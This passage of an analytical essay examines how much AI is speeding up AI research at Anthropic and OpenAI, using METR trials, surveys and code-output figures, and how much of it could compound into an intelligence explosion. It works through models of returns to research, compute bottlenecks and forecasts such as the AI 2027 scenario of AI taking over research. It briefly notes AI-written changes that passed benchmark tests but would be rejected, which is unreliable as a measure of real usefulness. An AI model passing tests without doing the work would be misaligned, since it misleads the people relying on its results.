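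Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose the company needed 50% more research labour every year to keep improving at the old pace, and hired enough people to supply it. At twice the pace, it uses up the easy ideas twice as fast and needs 125% more labour every year (1.5² = 2.25). The workforce still grows by only 50% a year, so the uplift from AI has to grow by another 50% a year to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months is about ten, but calls the figure very uncertain.

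Cotra warns against imagining each researcher as a team of ten. Instead, it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, and could read, talk and type ten times faster as well as think. If extra staff overlap as much as a λ of 0.5 implies, matching this would take a hundred times as many people. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number. (The comparison is about labour uplift, not how fast the models think.)

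The tenfold result depends heavily on which of METR's figures the calculation starts from. The table repeats the first two steps for several of them, assuming that software used to supply half of the growth and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| METR's estimate | Overall pace | Software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
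| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

Giving AI only 80% of the credit reduces the 7.8 to about six. The exponents matter even more. The main estimate would imply an uplift of about four if labour had an exponent of 0.7 and compute 0.3, and about 31 if the exponents were swapped.

The Cobb–Douglas form also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Amdahl's law assumes the opposite, and would rule out a factor of 2.8 if AI researchers used to spend more than about 36% of their time waiting for experiments. Either they waited less than that, or AI has helped them learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once. The second is quite plausible, because a clever researcher can often test an idea on a small model first.

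Cotra's qualitative argument is more secure than the number. As long as training compute and experiments also contribute to progress, labour uplift must be larger than the gain in pace.

### Asking the researchers

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models now give them about a 12-fold uplift. The agreement is less impressive because the calculation could also have produced an estimate of threefold or twentyfold.

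It is also hard to know what people mean by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the earlier figure of four. Taken literally, the figure means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without them. But an employee might be thinking only of the speed-up on tasks that AI helps with. By Amdahl's law, making half of someone's work 12 times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster.

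METR has repeatedly found reasons to distrust self-reports. Reviewing a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". In METR's own survey of AI users (METR, 2026), respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged this before.

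In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers felt that it had made them faster (METR, 2026).

That result applies only to the AI tools of February to June 2025. METR believes that developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026, but its next trial could not show how much faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, a trial will underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who had several agents working at once.

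An easier method is to look at records of what AI agents did. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven members of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. These figures cover only tasks for which people chose to use an agent, some of which may not have been worth doing by hand. They are therefore better used as an upper limit on someone's overall speed-up than as an estimate of it.

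### Comparing two models

METR's most recent trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In this pilot, published on 30 November, participants all tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further to adapt it. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

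People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times faster. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, since nobody had to guess how long the work would have taken. The task was also real AI research, though narrow, and a computer can measure the result exactly.

The 1.8 figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, not with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. For Fable 5 to make them ten times as fast, Opus 4.6 would need to have made them about 5.6 times as fast. The trial also measured hours of human work rather than elapsed time, so a slow model would do well if it could be left alone for longer.

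### Eight times as much code

AI companies can measure how much code their engineers produce without relying on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

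Kwa (2026) argues that the figure is still informative. If a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and researchers divide their time sensibly, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Some of Thomas Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

The same Cobb–Douglas form shows how such an argument can work. Suppose research depends equally on code and other work, so that output is proportional to C^½ × N^½, where C is code and N is other work. If coding becomes eight times faster, researchers who split their time equally between the two would do best to keep that split. They then produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, so their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

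The large increase in code is some evidence that research does not need code and other work in strictly fixed proportions. If it did, extra code would be useless without extra thinking, and researchers would have no reason to write eight times as much. For example, if coding took half their time and became instantaneous, they could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. The comments on Kwa's post discuss this case.

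The weak point is the assumption that the extra code is as useful as the old code. When code takes almost no effort to write, people will write more of it for minor purposes, such as a chart they look at once, and agents may use forty lines where a person would have used ten. If only half of the extra code was as useful as the old code, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.5, and output would rise by a factor of about 2.1. The gain also depends on how much of their time researchers had spent on code. If it was only a quarter, the full eightfold increase would raise their output by a factor of about 1.7.

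### Agents at work in OpenAI

OpenAI published two sets of measurements in 2026, one in September and one in November. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

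The most widely reported figure was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures only how long agents run. For each eight-hour human workday, agents, including those that other agents had started, ran for a total of 24.8 hours. Eight hours spent on a failed attempt count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery, so the figure does not show a fourfold increase in research.

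Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents in mid-August, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October, the figures had risen to $2,400 and $23,000. Emberson finds that the recent growth fits a doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). But all these amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so they also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

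Success rates are closer to what we want to know. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate roughly doubled on the shorter tasks in seven months and nearly tripled on the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. People who learn what agents are good at will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. Researchers may also assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

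The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Suppose a project were split equally between these two kinds of work, and agents did 79% of the first and 25% of the second. People would still have to do 48% of the original work, so they would finish about twice as fast. If agents did all of the monitoring, people would still finish only about 2.7 times as fast, because they would have to do 75% of the coding.

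The Rundown AI points out that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data, and that OpenAI's success charts left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, which is less vague than asking about "productivity". The median answer was 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff. In the Cobb–Douglas form with equal exponents, a team that loses 30% of its compute needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as much labour to compensate. A team that loses 40% of its staff needs the rest to do about 1.7 times as much. These answers therefore imply an uplift of only 1.4 to 1.7 times, whereas a tenfold uplift would make it worth giving up 90% of either.

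That is very far from the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. Differences between the companies or their models may explain some of the gap. The researchers may also have imagined using older agents instead of having none. Still, we would not expect a gap this large if both groups were measuring the same thing well.

OpenAI says in its September report that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, which suggests that the agents' help was having an effect beyond coding. But more experiments don't guarantee more discoveries, and people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

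### Tasks without a clear answer

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence for a faster pace comes from tasks with clear answers. Models can improve at these tasks without becoming correspondingly more useful. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed one popular benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of the company's tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

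Research depends heavily on decisions that no test can score immediately, such as which idea deserves a month of experiments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities that AI research needs (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that required judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

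Faster coding saves researchers time, but it doesn't ensure that they run the right experiments. A company that can afford a hundred large experiments a year will learn little if it chooses the wrong ones, even if agents write the code for them in an hour. At present people make most of those choices, so agents can make staff much more productive even if the models have poor judgement. That gain would be hard to sustain if the agents had to work without those people.

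According to METR's account of Anthropic, AI likewise could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers there described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

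## Could faster AI research keep accelerating itself?

The feedback version of premise 4 produces an intelligence explosion only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough for the next one to arrive sooner, even though the remaining discoveries are harder. Research that doubles its pace and then stays at that pace does not meet this condition.

AI could improve itself through better chips or better software. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build. The explosion they describe would therefore happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips.

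### More researchers against harder ideas

Most recent studies use a model that economists developed for technological progress in general. Let A be the quality of AI software, such as how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace, λ again measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, c·R^λ·A^(−β). If research effort stays the same and β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long.

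Full automation changes this because the software then does the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in step with A. Setting R = A gives

growth rate = c·A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the larger workforce achieves 2^λ times as much, but ideas become 2^β times harder to find. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

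The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as better software has recently taken to double training efficiency. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | Time for the 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.2 | 1.3 months | 2 years 2 months |
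| 1.4 | 11 days | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 12 hours | 10 months |

Nobody expects r to stay above 1 forever, since software will eventually approach physical limits.

If the value is below 1, progress would slow with each doubling and the acceleration would not last, but research could still speed up greatly at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI agents given up to eight hours for AI research tasks wrote about 500,000 tokens on average. Together, these figures imply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. Leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems.

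### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from whether its attempts succeed. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with how quickly the software became more efficient. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 there.

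Chan and colleagues project what would happen after full automation if these central estimates were right. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

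At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This projection assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else limits research. But it starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers.

The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work and delays should make it less than twice as fast. The timetable depends on λ as well as r. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the pace of progress would take about 32 months to rise tenfold instead of 17.

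Counting papers is also a poor way to measure research effort. Language models rely heavily on "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of papers about language leaves out some of the research that improved them. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a measure based on OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software became about three times as efficient each year. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight, so these figures imply an r of about 0.96. This measure leaves out university research, which OpenAI also drew on. If research effort grew more slowly at universities, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, the true r is higher.

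Another possible error comes from algorithms that work best in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But with only 10²⁵ operations, they are 2.5 times as efficient. The 2.5 figure is the relevant one for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

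Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, expects the effect to be small. Even in this example, though, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9 and one of 1.9 to 1.45. AI companies could find the real correction by testing their new algorithms at the previous year's scale, and Davidson urges them to publish the results.

### The philosophical case against acceleration

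In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that the history of technology better supports the opposite view. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

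This shows that ideas about chips became harder to find, but the model already allows for that through β. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled only 4.2 times (18 ≈ 2^4.2), so r is about 5. If chips had been doing the research, and each doubling of density had doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. Thorstad's example is therefore compatible with an explosion. The true figure for researchers alone is lower than 5 because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and colleagues measure effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.

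Thorstad also argues that computers have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. How much this weighs against accelerating progress depends on the scale used to measure the gains. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, and steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. Nobody knows which scale is right for the ability to do AI research, and the answer could make r higher or lower.

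It is reasonable to demand strong evidence, but defenders of the model don't have to show that growth could continue to infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares the model with exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well even though the process later levels off. If AI research accelerated for two years and then stopped, the model would still have been right about the period that most concerns us, despite being wrong about the end.

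Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the model also leaves out improvements in the AI researchers' intelligence. If A measures efficiency, the equations describe an explosion only in the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would probably make little difference to the world. Adding better researchers as well as more of them could make progress faster than the model predicts, so Ord suggests treating the model as something like a lower bound.

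### A shortage of chips for experiments

Setting R = A leaves out experiment compute. Suppose research effort depends on computing power K and labour L in the Cobb–Douglas form, with exponents of two-thirds and one-third:

R = K^⅔ × L^⅓

If K is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%, and doubling research effort takes eight times as many researchers. Research effort therefore grows only a third as fast with software quality as the simple model assumes, so r has to be above 3, rather than 1, for growth to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill make this correction in an appendix, which lowers their estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, all below the original threshold of 1. Even with the equal exponents that Cotra uses, the highest estimate is only 0.95.

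The correction may be too large, because better software can also let experiments use less computing power. If a new method trains the same small model with half the computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. Labour and the number of experiments then both double, and the correction disappears. But this works only if the experiments can stay small. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, making each operation more efficient doesn't let them run more tests for each new model.

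In March 2024, researchers interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about this problem. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes the scenario they discussed. Each employee of an AI company has 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a person, so the company has 900 times as much thinking. The supply of chips for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on extra chips. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Even the highest guess is only one forty-fifth of the increase in thinking.

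Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main bottleneck. One said that a queue of experiments was already waiting for chips. They also described ways to learn more from the same chips:

- AI researchers could monitor every experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear.
- They could avoid subtle mistakes, including experiments that run correctly but answer the wrong question.
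- They could run many more small experiments, which are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code.
- They could work on improvements that need few chips, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

Small experiments can mislead, however. One employee said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested the method only on small models could have abandoned it.

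The interviews are weak evidence for any particular number. Forethought found the five employees through its own professional contacts and thinks their views best represent people who expect fast progress. The employees' guesses also assume a workforce of fixed quality and speed, so they indicate how large the first jump might be, not whether progress would keep accelerating.

### Can researchers replace chips?

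In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies change the mix of two inputs when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

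| Elasticity | What it means for research | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | More labour can make up for a shortage of computing power | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | More labour always helps, but less and less | r × labour's exponent above 1 |
| Below 1 | Computing power eventually limits progress | Ideas that get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

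Their 27 observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured experiment compute by the number of operations, the elasticity was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

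The two results differ because a computing operation became much cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive. As the price of operations fell, companies bought far more of them per researcher, which looks like replacing labour with computing power. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of running one experiment on that scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing and apparently could not hire more people instead, which suggests that labour is a poor replacement for large experiments.

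Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for experiments as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. The ratio also determines the number of large experiments a company could run, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

An elasticity below 1 could still allow a very large speed-up, a possibility Davidson examines in an earlier essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* One common version of the formula, with an elasticity of about 0.83, implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 32 times at that elasticity, four times at 0.67 and two times at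 0.5. Progress could not accelerate without limit in any of these cases, but a 30-fold speed-up would count as an intelligence explosion in current usage, unlike a twofold one.

AI companies could settle much of this by experiment. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group improves the software. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, though only a few companies can afford the large runs.

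### Training runs that take months

Training a leading model can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks. It would double six or seven times during a three-month run, so the new model would be badly out of date by the time its training finished.

Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this. A company can improve a model it has already trained, through further training or better tools. It can also use more efficient methods to reach the same ability with a shorter run. If efficiency doubles, a three-month training run takes six weeks. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

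A minimum training time would prevent one kind of explosion but not another. Ord uses "generation time" for the length of one feedback loop, from an AI system to the improved system it helps build. The equations with dA/dt treat this time as zero, as if every tiny improvement helped the researchers immediately. If each loop takes at least three months, software quality cannot become infinite in a finite time, just as a fixed wait in each of Yudkowsky's doublings kept the machines' speed finite.

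Growth can still be faster than exponential even if generations don't get shorter. Suppose four generations take three months each, and they improve the software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year it is 1,024 times better, and the fifth generation improves it by another factor of 32. Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to shrink to almost nothing, because training time would probably reach some minimum. Such a minimum would affect the late stages of an explosion much more than the early ones.

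The model's most basic assumption is that no essential part of the research still requires people. If some tasks still need people, those tasks limit the pace, as Amdahl's law implies. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but they say there are no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. A limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once, like the one Trammell proposes, would also slow the feedback.

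### Algorithms, data and computing power

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. A fixed stock of chips would be a serious obstacle if that growth had come mainly from larger training runs. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. backslashN (2026) mentions in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes training after the first stage.

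IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, similarly expects that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

This is good evidence that software can improve quickly without much larger training runs. It is weaker evidence that it could do so without more chips, because the 10²⁶ operations don't include those used in the experiments that led to the better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

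Better software also includes better data, which thinking alone may not supply. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared how much data and methods had improved pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They trained small models by combining the best public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the best public text collections from each of those years. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models and methods.

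Ho and Whitfill say that such a finding could make a software explosion less likely. AI researchers can filter existing text more carefully, but they can't make people write more. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But models can also learn from other data, and AI agents can quickly test which changes to a training method help. Patel and Han's largest runs also used only about 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the proportions may be different for leading models.

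### Forecasts for 2027

On 10 November, forecasters at the AI Futures Project concluded that the feedback would probably become very strong within about a year. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its members had since predicted later dates, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

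They forecast two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have no human researchers than have the world's best ones and no AI. All the authors think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The second is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and they give a 35–65% chance that this will arrive before 2028.

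The forecasters used several methods to estimate when the first milestone will arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that researchers report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
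| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of software feedback by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The method based on Anthropic's research is the easiest to reproduce. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If it kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 100% in November 2027. The last few per cent could take much longer, because AI probably completed the easier tasks first, but further acceleration would bring the date forward.

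The last method gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times with different assumptions, then kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026. Even under the assumptions of the author who expected the fastest progress, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed. The remaining runs tend to be ones in which research accelerates very quickly, so they predict an early date. Filtering runs this way is the right response to new evidence if the model is basically sound, but an outcome that was very unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date became later.

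The six methods mostly agree, but several rely on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If Anthropic's progress had another cause, most of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

The group has also revised its views in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been only about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published less than three months before the November forecast, barely changed the group's dates. By November, the group calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

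Others also reconsidered their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's acceleration had little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of the same training methods a year later. If so, its faster pace came from a one-time improvement that OpenAI had already made, and we have no reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

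This explanation fits the timing well, but it can't account for a more recent change at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed how well 13 of OpenAI's models predicted text from the company's own code after pretraining. Log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it could not have improved these scores directly. Larger training runs or better data could have, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from AI researchers.

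In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration METR found, after initially accepting METR's conclusions. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an important cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. In one model Tadepalli uses, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That is about a quarter of the increase METR found, so experiment compute could be an important cause but not the only one. If a company needs more and more chips to keep accelerating, the feedback cannot become an explosion on a fixed supply.

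Tadepalli also finds the reported gains in labour hard to believe. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The 98% figure assumes a λ of about 0.5, at which fifty times as many researchers count as only seven times as many. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up far less than that, and Tadepalli calculates that their answers imply an overall speed-up from AI of only 1.10 to 1.12. But the survey asked them to compare the best agents with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the full effect is larger.

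Tadepalli sees Google's recent success as further evidence against a strong feedback loop. Its Gemini 4 models have nearly caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, although many people thought those companies' better internal models would keep them ahead. If AI systems doing research were already the main source of progress, the companies with the best systems should be pulling away. The argument is suggestive, but Google could have caught up by spending more on chips, and it may still be behind on unreleased models.

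Finally, Tadepalli disputes the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is better than experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project's model treats this step mostly as further progress in AI research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence later often think AI will first need data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR measured how quickly Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks, so its results give these people no reason to change their minds.
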